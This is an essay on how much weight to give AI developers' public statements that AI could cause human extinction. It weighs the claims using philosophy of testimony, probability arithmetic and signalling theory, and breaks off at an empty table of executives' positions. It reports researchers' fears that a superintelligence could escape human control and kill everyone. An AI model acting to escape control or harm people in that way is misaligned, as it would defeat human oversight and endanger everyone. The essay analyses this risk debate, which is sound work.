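# What AI Developers Say They Believe, and What It Is Evidence For

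## The argument from what AI developers believe

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence often cite the beliefs of those who build it. The usual argument is that researchers at the leading AI companies think their technology might wipe out humanity, and they know that technology better than anyone else does, so the public and its lawmakers should take the danger seriously. This is an appeal to insiders, an argument that a claim about AI deserves belief because people who build AI believe it. An insider here is a current or former employee or executive of a company that builds leading AI models. Specialists had known the argument for years. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 catalogue from AI Impacts, lists expert opinion as one of its entries. But the argument reached a mass audience only in September 2026, through three posts on the social network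 X.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could "kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance, as a personal estimate, at ">10% within the next decade". Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)." Marks also wrote that this could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reported all three statements the next morning. Coxon's post had more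 than 150 million views within two days, as Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

All three used terms from their field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser term for AI that roughly matches people across all kinds of tasks, and many researchers expect it to come first. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon develop itself without human involvement and that the industry needed a "brake pedal", as Isidore reported in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. Alignment is the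 work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and Hubinger conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is his p(doom) for a ten-year period.

The warnings concern systems that do not exist yet. Maxwell (2026) noted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*, Hubinger worries specifically about superintelligence arising through recursive self-improvement.

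A developer's belief can be evidence about AI, since if the people closest to the technology fear it, perhaps it is dangerous. It can also be evidence about the developer, which is how the computer scientist Cal Newport used it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He denied that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own, but still condemned a company whose staff think they are building something so deadly.

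### Five things the appeal must establish

Anyone who wants to argue from Marks's sentence to a conclusion about AI, and from there to a law, has to show five things.

1. Meaning: the words mean what the person quoting them takes them to mean.
2. Sincerity: the speaker believes them.
3. Reliability: the belief tracks the truth, so that people in the speaker's position would be less likely to hold it if it were false.
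4. Representativeness: the speaker represents the group named.
5. Relevance to policy: the conclusion bears on the policy proposed.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold. Suppose that Marks and nearly all developers believe, sincerely and with good reason, that extinction is a possibility too serious to ignore. A reader who concludes that they expect extinction has misunderstood what they mean, even though their testimony is sound.

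Developers might profess a fear they do not feel. Axios noted that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors incumbents. Even if the fear is insincere, the danger could be real, because developers who privately think AI is safe may be wrong. Marks's sentence reports what other people believe rather than Marks's own fear, so it depends on the honesty of the colleagues Marks has listened to as well as on Marks's honesty.

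Some readers grant the sincerity and stop at reliability. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, pointed out that people in this circle have been spelling out the same fear for about two decades, since long before there was a stock market listing to promote, and thought they had earned the right to be believed about their own beliefs. Goedecke was torn about the danger itself, and in the end went with the intuition that extinction is "too silly to credit". Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, likewise called Coxon genuine but described lab employees, Anthropic's above all, as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. (Lambert also granted that many of them had been right about AI's progress "again and again", which cuts the other way.)

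Marks wrote "AI developers" without specifying all, most or some of them. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views but is not sure they are a majority. A writer can easily make a claim about a group true by accident through how they define the group. In a footnote, Goedecke said the post would use "AI researcher" almost as a synonym for someone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone. Under that definition, the claim that AI researchers believe this could hardly be false.

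The remaining question is what policy should follow if developers do believe it and are right. Marks wants to slow down, and signed an open letter saying so. But Marks also writes that, apart from commercial incentives, developers carry on despite the risk because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise develop the technology less safely or abuse it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has just joined its board and safety committee, expects humanity to lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment methods. It also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence outright. So people who share roughly the same fear have concluded that they should slow development, continue it, oversee it from within a company or outlaw it. They differ mostly in their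 beliefs about what rivals would do and whether anyone could enforce a halt, which Marks's sentence doesn't cover. Forlini made a related complaint that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project that anyone could shut down.

The chance that all five requirements hold is lower than the chance that any one does. A reader who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33% (0.8^5). This is the chance that this particular argument succeeds, not the chance that AI is dangerous, which technical arguments or experiments could support whatever Marks thinks. In practice, a weak step more often reduces the support for the conclusion than removes it.

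The same reasoning applies to insider claims that aren't gloomy. *AI Industry Leaders*, a list of insider quotations kept by the campaign group ControlAI, includes one from January 2025 in which Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI within three years at 50%. An investor who buys shares because of such a forecast is relying on insiders' beliefs and has the same five gaps to close. Often the same person makes both kinds of claim. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity and said that otherwise things would go "really, really great". Anyone who cites Amodei on only the danger or only the promise, and dismisses the other, should explain why they treat the two differently.

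### What "could" commits a speaker to

Meaning comes before the other four, because we can't usefully ask whether a belief is sincere or well founded until we know what the belief is. Taken literally, "could" is true of any outcome with a probability above zero. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in two can both endorse Marks's sentence.

Ordinary listeners take "can" to mean more than that. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) gave people ranges of outcomes and asked them to complete sentences about them. If laptop batteries last from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the top of the range, whether the outcomes were good or bad. In a further experiment on how people understand such sentences, even "can" implied a probable outcome. Speakers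 therefore use "can" to describe extremes, which are mostly unlikely, but listeners expect those extremes to happen. A later review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, calls speakers' use of "can" to signal "up to" or "at most" an extremity effect.

The experiments used "can", which is probably a little firmer than "could", and the reported example is a battery, so applying the findings to human extinction is a guess, though a reasonable one. If the guess is right, "AI could kill us all" describes an outcome at the far end of the range, but much of the audience hears a forecast. A reader of AI Impacts raised the same objection to the catalogue of ten arguments. The reader could not tell whether it was meant to show that catastrophe is possible or that it is likely, and noticed that the entry on expert opinion mentioned a risk of 5%.

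The context supports reading Marks's "could" as something like "likely enough to act on", but it doesn't support a specific probability. Marks also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and people do not usually feel that way about one chance in a million. A skeptic who takes "could" to mean only that the outcome is possible, as it is possible that an asteroid could kill everyone, is therefore also misreading it.

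"Could" can also describe an ability. "This dog could kill a child" means that the dog is strong enough to do it, not that it intends to. Hubinger used "could" in one sentence and gave the percentage in the next, where the percentage most naturally means a greater than 10% chance that AI does kill everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combined the two in its headline. Read strictly, the headline means a more than 10% chance that it is possible for AI to kill all humans, or that AI will acquire the means to. Maxwell's headline dropped the "could", which is closer to what Hubinger seems to have meant, but it also dropped the "more than".

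### Which catastrophe

Some people use "existential risk" and "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The definition can change an estimate substantially. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major lab gave a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent human disempowerment by then. Either number could be reported as that researcher's p(doom). Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to discuss but considers AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, well worth debating. Lambert would therefore give opposite answers to a survey question about "serious AI risk" and one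 about extinction.

Hubinger named the outcome unambiguously as "kill all humans". Marks included other outcomes by adding "(or similarly bad outcomes)". It is hard to say which outcome Amodei's number refers to. Axios described it in 2024 as AI destroying humanity, while in September 2026 one Axios article described it as a catastrophic outcome and another as things going "really, really badly". Amodei spoke on more than one occasion and may have meant the same event each time.

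One fair reply to this sorting is Goedecke's observation that a person who thinks AI might kill 99% of humanity would favor the same policies as one who thinks it might kill everybody. That seems right for those two outcomes. It does not apply to a wave of cyberattacks, or to a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything, because the remedies for those might be quite different.

News reports make the predicted event and its deadline even less clear. Christiano warned of an irreversible "loss of control" in which "most people could die", but Semafor described this as extinction in its headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) combined two of Marks's sentences into one belief about extinction "in the next few years" and left out the similarly bad outcomes Marks had included. Coxon's deadline was the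 end of the decade, but Leong (2026) changed it to 2036 in the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. Other errors understate the original claim, as when PBS changed Coxon's "people building AI" to "some" of them and "kill us all" to "threaten human life".

### What a stated 10% means

A percentage is less of an improvement on the vague "could" than it seems. No p(doom) is a measured frequency, because nobody has observed many civilizations build superintelligence and recorded how many survived. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". The wide range of estimates supports this. Axios's tally runs from safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, who founded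 AMI Labs.

The same p(doom) can reflect quite different states of mind. A researcher might think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will go in a way that carries a 50% risk of extinction, and an 80% chance that it will go in a way that carries none. The researcher's p(doom) is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0, or 10%. An actuary who has seen one in ten comparable ventures end in ruin would also say 10%. A single good experiment might move the researcher's estimate to 50% or to zero, but would barely change the actuary's. Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) is often more like the researcher's estimate, "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", in the words of Axios.

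Hubinger's figure also depends on a forecast about timing. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, then the chance of extinction within ten years is roughly the chance that superintelligence arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone once it has arrived. If the total is 10%, a 50% chance of arrival implies a 20% chance that superintelligence then kills everyone, while a 20% chance of arrival implies a 50% chance, which is a much more pessimistic view of the technology. Hubinger's post did not give these two probabilities. Christiano's warning, by contrast, was conditional ("If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment"), so comparing it with Hubinger's 10% requires an estimate of how likely that condition is.

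The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out one scale for how probable a judgment is and another for how much confidence the analyst has in it. Public statements of p(doom) almost never include a confidence rating. Without one, outsiders interpret the number by comparing it with familiar risks, where one in ten would be a scandal. Axios, for example, asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison is misleading about where the number comes from, because aviation has a long record of flights to count and AI has nothing like it. It is better as a guide to action, since a passenger who heard that announcement would want the new aircraft kept on the ground even if the figure expressed ignorance. The ignorance matters more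 to somebody who wants to use the 10% as evidence, because a number that mostly reflects how little the speaker knows gives listeners little reason to move their own estimates toward it.

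## When a stated belief is evidence for what is believed

The usual measure of how far a developer's belief should change anyone else's mind is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If developers would profess the same fear whether AI was safe or deadly, the ratio is 1 and their fear is no evidence either way, however deeply they feel it. If they would be twice as likely to profess it if AI was deadly, the ratio is 2.

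### Deceiving and being deceived

The philosopher David Hume gave an early and still useful account of testimony in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that people trust witnesses because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts, not because anything in the nature of testimony makes it true, and that they should trust witnesses less where experience gives them reason to. Hume was wary of witnesses who contradict each other, who are few or of doubtful character, who have an interest in what they affirm, or who insist too strongly. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the witness "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event had happened.

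Evidence that a speaker is sincere does little to show that the speaker is reliable, because a sincere speaker may have been deceived. Hume's example was a story in Tacitus in which the emperor Vespasian cures a blind man in Alexandria with spittle. Eyewitnesses went on confirming the story after Vespasian's family had fallen from power and could no longer reward a lie. Hume thought the evidence was about as strong as such evidence gets, and still rejected the miracle. He also noticed that a prophet may first have "made a convert of himself". Lambert's remark about the "religious energy" of lab employees similarly questions their reliability while granting that they mean what they say.

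Hume also describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince had "reasoned justly", because frost was unlike anything in his experience and so needed very strong testimony, but the prince was wrong. Extinction caused by AI is more like the frost than like a miracle, because it would break no law of nature, though nobody has seen anything like it. A skeptic can reasonably start from a low prior (the probability they assign before hearing the testimony) and still be mistaken.

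Many philosophers think that Hume asks too much of listeners. C. A. J. Coady treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception or memory (Metanexus, *The Epistemology of Testimony*). Coady objects that hardly anyone has time to check enough reports about history, medicine or biology to establish that testimony is generally reliable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). Philosophers on Coady's side say that we may believe what people tell us unless we have reason to doubt it.

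That dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because listeners have reasons for doubt. Developers have money at stake, and people with similar credentials contradict them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in *Experts* (2001) that a default right to believe each speaker doesn't help when two of them disagree, since nobody can believe both.

### Tests for a listener who is not an expert

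Goldman asked how a novice who will remain a novice could have good grounds for trusting one expert over a rival. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The first of these is hard to use because much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot check. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. This is only a weak sign of greater knowledge, because a practiced debater can look well informed without being so.

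Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, since an interest can bias the judgment of a sincere researcher or affect which studies a company pays for. Goldman worried more about a bias that affects a whole field, because a novice who sought a second opinion would then be asking someone with the same bias. Marin raises the same problem for experts who advise on politics in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion in Contexts of Political Deliberation*.

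Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2000, only specialists could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether they were right. Novices can therefore judge experts by predictions whose dates have passed. This works for forecasts of what AI models would be able to do by a certain date, but not for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that they were correct. A listener has to judge an extinction forecast by the forecaster's record on questions that can be checked, and may doubt that skill at those carries over to extinction.

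The informal logician Douglas Walton approached the same problem by asking how a listener should respond. The simplest argument from expertise is that a source is an expert in some subject and asserts a claim within it, so the claim is true. *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) treats this argument as reasonable but provisional. A listener may accept the conclusion for now, but has to withdraw that acceptance if the arguer leaves any of six critical questions unanswered. The table applies these questions to Marks's statement about what AI developers believe.

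| Walton's question | Applied to Marks's statement | Step it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How much do these developers know about AI? | Reliability |
| Field | Does knowing how to train and oversee models make someone an expert on whether humanity would survive superintelligence? | Reliability |
| Opinion | Does "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" imply the claim that the arguer is now making? | Meaning |
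| Trustworthiness | Are Marks and the colleagues Marks describes honest and careful? | Sincerity |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree, including those outside the labs? | Representativeness and reliability |
| Backup evidence | What evidence do the developers have for the belief? | Reliability |

Walton's six critical questions don't cover relevance to policy, because his scheme only assesses whether a claim is true. He also observed that everyday arguments very often cite experts without naming them or giving enough detail to trace the group. The phrase "AI developers believe" has this fault, although Marks is named as the person reporting the belief. Walton warned too of a halo effect, in which listeners give an authority too much credit and feel presumptuous asking questions.

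Walton also uses a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that helps with the charge that developers are only marketing. If an object looks red, it probably is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it *undercuts* that inference, since the object would look red in any case, but doesn't *rebut* the conclusion, because the object may still be red. Similarly, showing that a company would talk about danger whatever the facts were removes a reason to believe in the danger without giving a reason to believe in safety.

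In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi rejects arguments from expert opinion altogether. He cites evidence that under uncertainty experts' judgments are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. Walton replied to an earlier version of this argument that Mizrahi had attacked only the bare form, "an expert says so, therefore it is so", and ignored the other premises that a listener can question. Walton seems right about the logic, but forecasting an unprecedented event is a clear case of judgment under uncertainty, so Mizrahi's evidence is still a reason to trust such forecasts from AI developers less than, say, astronomers' predictions of an eclipse.

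### How much proof of sincerity can add

A small calculation helps separate sincerity from reliability. Let H be a claim, for instance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless developers change course. Let B be the proposition that a particular developer believes H, and let S be the developer's statement of that belief. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that the developer would believe H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. These two numbers describe reliability. Suppose also that the developer would make the statement with probability 0.9 if they believed it and 0.3 if they didn't, perhaps because it attracts investors or pleases colleagues. These describe sincerity. Finally, assume that the truth of H affects the statement only by affecting the belief. Then:

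P(S | H) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

P(S | not H) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54

The statement's likelihood ratio is 0.78/0.54, or about 1.44. A listener who started at 5% (odds of 1 to 19) multiplies those odds by 1.44 and ends up at about 7%.

Suppose a private diary proves beyond doubt that the developer meant the statement. The listener then knows B itself and no longer needs to rely on the statement. The ratio rises to 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the 5% becomes about 9.5%. Further proof of sincerity, such as a second diary or a lie-detector test, would not raise it any higher, because the listener is already certain what the developer believes and can doubt only the developer's judgment.

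Better judgment makes a far bigger difference. Suppose the original developer, whose honesty is doubtful and who has no diary, would believe H with probability only 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio of their bare statement is then 0.78/0.36, or about 2.2, which takes the listener to about 10%. That makes the statement slightly stronger evidence for H than proof of sincere belief from the developer with poorer judgment. If the better judge also had a diary, the ratio would be 8 and the listener would reach about 30%. A speaker's sincerity limits how much the audience can learn from their judgment, but it cannot make up for poor judgment.

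Suppose a skeptic attacks the developer's sincerity. If the developer was equally likely to make the statement whether or not they believed it, the ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 5%, as with the red light. If the skeptic can prove that the developer privately *disbelieves* H, then on the same numbers the listener should fall to about 1.7%, since developers more often disbelieve H when it is false. Proof that the developer is bluffing is therefore some evidence of safety, but the listener should keep about a third of the original probability.

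A statement can be good evidence that something is true even when the speaker doesn't believe it. In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, described in *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a creationist teacher reads the textbooks and accurately teaches fourth graders about evolution without believing in it. Lackey argues that the children still learn from the teacher. A company spokesperson who reads out an engineering team's findings might be in the same position, and a report that a large group compiles in pieces can contain conclusions that no member held before it appeared. In these cases, whether a listener should trust the statement depends on how reliable the process that produced it is, and the speaker's sincerity hardly matters.

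Anyone who tries this with their own numbers needs a prior that doesn't already include the testimony. A reader who arrived at 5% partly because AI developers seem worried can't raise it again for the same reason. The example also treats belief as all or nothing, while Hubinger and others give probabilities. Someone who puts extinction at 10% does not believe that it will happen, so B would have to become something like "puts the chance at 10% or more", with new values for how often developers would think so in each case.

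### Cheap talk and costly signals

Speakers lose little by making most statements about AI, whether or not the statements are true. Economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) complained that economists treated it inconsistently, sometimes assuming that communication generally leads to efficient outcomes and sometimes that nobody would ever believe it, and they thought both assumptions were wrong.

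In the classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), an expert who knows something a listener does not sends the listener a message. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. The two would choose slightly different actions, so the expert has an incentive to use the information strategically and, as Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note, the listener has reason to interpret the advice in light of the expert's bias. Sobel and Crawford found that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, the expert divides the range of possibilities into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth.

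An example shows why the report has to be coarse. Suppose the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, the expert wants 0.1 more than that, and each is worse off by the square of the gap between the level they want and the level chosen. If the listener took exact numbers at face value, an expert who saw 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would learn to mark reports down, the expert would exaggerate further, and exact numbers would stop meaning anything.

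But the expert can still credibly send one of two rough messages, "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The listener responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 wants precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below 0.3 the expert prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the expert has no reason to lie. As the expert's bias grows, the messages carry less information, and once the bias reaches 0.25, the listener might as well ignore them.

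If developers' statements work anything like this, a developer with a stake in the answer could be believable on whether there is a serious problem but not on whether the chance is 10% or 5%. But the model assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias, and people disagree about which way developers' interests point. Talk of extinction might make a product sound powerful, or it might scare customers and bring in regulators. In *Living with Ignorance*, Alexander Guerrero asks what to do when all the experts may have interests of their own, or when we don't know which of them are biased, and suggests that we are often in this situation.

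One way to test whether someone holds a stated belief is to look for acts that would leave them worse off if they didn't hold it. The standard model of such costly signals is Michael Spence's account of education. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler, 2008), a set of lecture slides, gives a simple numerical version. Able workers produce 3 and less able workers produce 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Education does not change what either group produces, but it costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. Suppose employers pay educated workers 3 and everyone else 1. After the cost of education, an able worker nets 2, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it, while a less able worker would net 0. Only able workers therefore choose to study, so employers can infer ability from a diploma.

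This works because the sacrifice is harder for one kind of worker than for the other. Employers would learn nothing from a sacrifice that both could make equally easily, however large it was. Likewise, a developer who gives up a fortune reveals a belief only if people without that belief would seldom do the same. Someone who is already rich, or who has a better offer elsewhere, might give up the fortune without holding the belief.

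A costly signal also has the same limit as a diary, because it can almost settle what a person believes without making the belief more reliable. Suppose 3% of developers who believe H would make some sacrifice over it, against 0.1% of those who don't. The sacrifice is then thirty times as likely from a believer. But with the reliability figures of the first example, its likelihood ratio for H is about 1.92, which raises the listener's probability for H from 5% to about 9.2%.

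People with a stake in a question can convey information without sacrificing anything if what they say runs against their interest. When a drug company pays for a study that finds its drug doesn't work, readers have little reason to suspect the company of arranging the result. Speakers also have more reason to be careful when someone can later check a claim and punish a false one, in court or through damage to their reputation. And many people dislike lying even when they would lose nothing by it. So a listener who learns that a speaker has an interest should ask how likely the speaker, given that interest, would be to make this particular statement without believing it.

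### How many witnesses there really are

One developer's statement with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the listener's confidence from 5% to 9.5%. If ten such statements were independent, their ratios would multiply to 1,024 and the listener's confidence would reach 98%. That is far too high, because the statements are not independent.

Goldman worked out how much evidence a second believer adds for a hypothesis. The combined likelihood ratio is the first believer's ratio multiplied by a second ratio, which is how much more likely the second person is to agree with the first if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A guru's slavish disciple agrees in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and the disciple adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is 40% whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such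 a person a non-discriminating reflector.

A second developer can fall anywhere between a reflector and an independent witness. Suppose the second developer would agree with the first with probability 0.9 if H were true and 0.75 if it were false. The likelihood ratio for the second developer's agreement is then 1.2, which brings the combined ratio to 2.4 and the listener's probability for H to about 11%. If the second developer had been fully independent, that probability would have been about 17%. Agreement adds evidence when the second developer had a real chance of catching the first one's mistake, either by reaching the belief through separate evidence or by looking for flaws in the first one's reasons and finding none.

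Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on whether another holds the same view. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their ideas from the same third person. Goldman's worry applies well to AI developers, who read the same papers, move between the same few companies and make friends there. People who already took superintelligence seriously were also probably more likely to apply for the jobs. Those who share sources, training, employers or friends tend to make the same errors.

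Statisticians have a simple formula for how much this matters. If n people each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A joint letter with 1,300 signers would then be worth about 3.3 independent witnesses if ρ is 0.3, and about 20 if ρ is 0.05. These values are illustrative, as nobody has measured the correlation for AI developers. The formula also assumes that everyone's errors are equally large and every pair equally correlated, but two members of the same team probably share more errors than two people at rival labs. It describes averages of numerical estimates, so it gives only a sense of scale for signatures on a letter.

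As a group grows, its effective number of independent witnesses approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten witnesses count as 2.7 independent ones, and the next 1,290 add only about 0.6. Ten people from a different background, with errors unrelated to the first group's, would add another 2.7 even if they were just as correlated with one another. Agreement from outsiders would therefore strengthen an appeal to insiders more than agreement from additional insiders.

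Agreement is not suspicious in itself, because the correlation in the formula is between people's errors. A thousand mathematicians who accept a proof agree because each of them can follow it, and their agreement is excellent evidence. A belief shared by developers could be the same kind of evidence, but judging that requires knowing how they came to hold it, which a list of names does not include.

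A developer who does *not* believe H is evidence against it. With the reliability figures of the first example, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so one such developer more than cancels one believer if the two are independent. Goldman concluded that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He said that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice should not side with the creationists for that reason.

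### Whether beliefs matter once the arguments are public

Some of the people most worried about AI think developers' beliefs are a distraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. In an entry in the book's online FAQ called *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they answer "No" and then largely dismiss the question. They argue that the danger is equally real whether executives profit or lose by talking about it. Knowing whether executives are hyping their products helps a little in judging how far to trust them, but tells us almost nothing about how a superhuman machine would behave. To learn that, Yudkowsky and Soares write, people have to "engage with the arguments themselves".

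Yudkowsky's general principle is that argument screens off authority. Suppose that a driver's passenger announces that the car is nearly out of fuel. That is evidence, until the driver looks at the gauge. If the passenger had been going by the same gauge, the driver can now ignore what the passenger thinks. In the same way, the truth about AI produces evidence, and the evidence produces the experts' beliefs. A listener who has all the evidence and arguments, A, learns nothing more from the experts' belief in the claim:

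P(H | A and B) = P(H | A)

The strength of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it, so a good argument from an unknown person can be better evidence than a bare assertion from a famous one. Even proof that every chief executive was lying about their beliefs wouldn't weaken the arguments for AI risk. Nor does a bad argument become better because the worried researchers who make it are sincere.

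The equation holds only if the listener can judge the arguments and has seen everything that the expert has. Most people can't judge the arguments. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for laypeople to settle a disagreement between experts themselves, because experts' training gives them a significant edge. The paper is also pessimistic about laypeople assessing the experts instead. A plausible argument about the goals that an AI might acquire in training is the kind of argument whose gaps an amateur would miss. Yudkowsky grants part of this, saying that some reliance on good authorities always remains because they are more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and because judging a step in an argument may take years of experience.

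At the opposite extreme, Linda Zagzebski holds that a genuine authority's word replaces your own reasons on a matter rather than adding to them. Lackey objects that this would justify people in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who told them that women are inferior to men. Zagzebski's view also fits AI developers poorly, since it is unsettled whether anyone is an authority on superintelligence. A sensible middle course for most listeners is to follow the arguments as far as they can and give testimony more weight where they can't.

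The second condition fails when experts have private evidence. Employees of a frontier lab may have used models that the public hasn't seen, or read unpublished test results. Their beliefs then reflect evidence missing from A, and someone who has read every public argument can still learn from them. How much depends on the claim. The fear that a superintelligence would kill everyone is about two decades old, as Goedecke noted, which makes it older than any frontier lab. Private evidence therefore can't explain why these employees first came to believe it, and an outsider can look at much the same arguments that persuaded them. But private evidence could well explain why some of them now expect a superintelligence within a few years.

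Even Yudkowsky and Soares cite testimony in the same FAQ entry, including warnings from a Nobel laureate, the world's most cited scientist, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers. This is consistent if they cite it to persuade readers that the arguments are worth reading. Few people will study a technical argument about human extinction without some sign that it isn't nonsense, which the worry of several hundred people who work on the technology provides. Justifying a few evenings of reading takes much less evidence than justifying belief in the conclusion, so testimony that raises someone's confidence in the conclusion only from 5% to 7% could still be reason enough to start.

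## Public statements by executives and the charge of marketing

The public hears from the heads of AI companies more often than from other insiders, and few people have a larger financial stake in public opinion of AI. Some of them were talking about human extinction long before there was much money in AI. In June 2011, when asked how likely extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, Shane Legg of DeepMind answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." ControlAI's list of insider quotations includes that remark and Elon Musk's guess from October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI later that year, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That summer he predicted that AI would probably destroy the world, but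 that people would build "great companies" first.

In 2023 executives began to issue warnings together. That May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed, as did Bill Gates. The statement gives no probability or date and proposes no policy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%. Signing did not commit anyone to any action. Two months earlier, Musk and others had signed an open letter that went further and called for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) points out that none of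 the executives who called for the moratorium kept to it.

The table shows how the positions of seven executives have developed, using quotations from ControlAI's list and two other collections. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely for Obsolete, compiles what the heads of the largest technology companies had said by December 2024. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports where executives stood on a slowdown in September 2026.

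| Executive | Up to 2018 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
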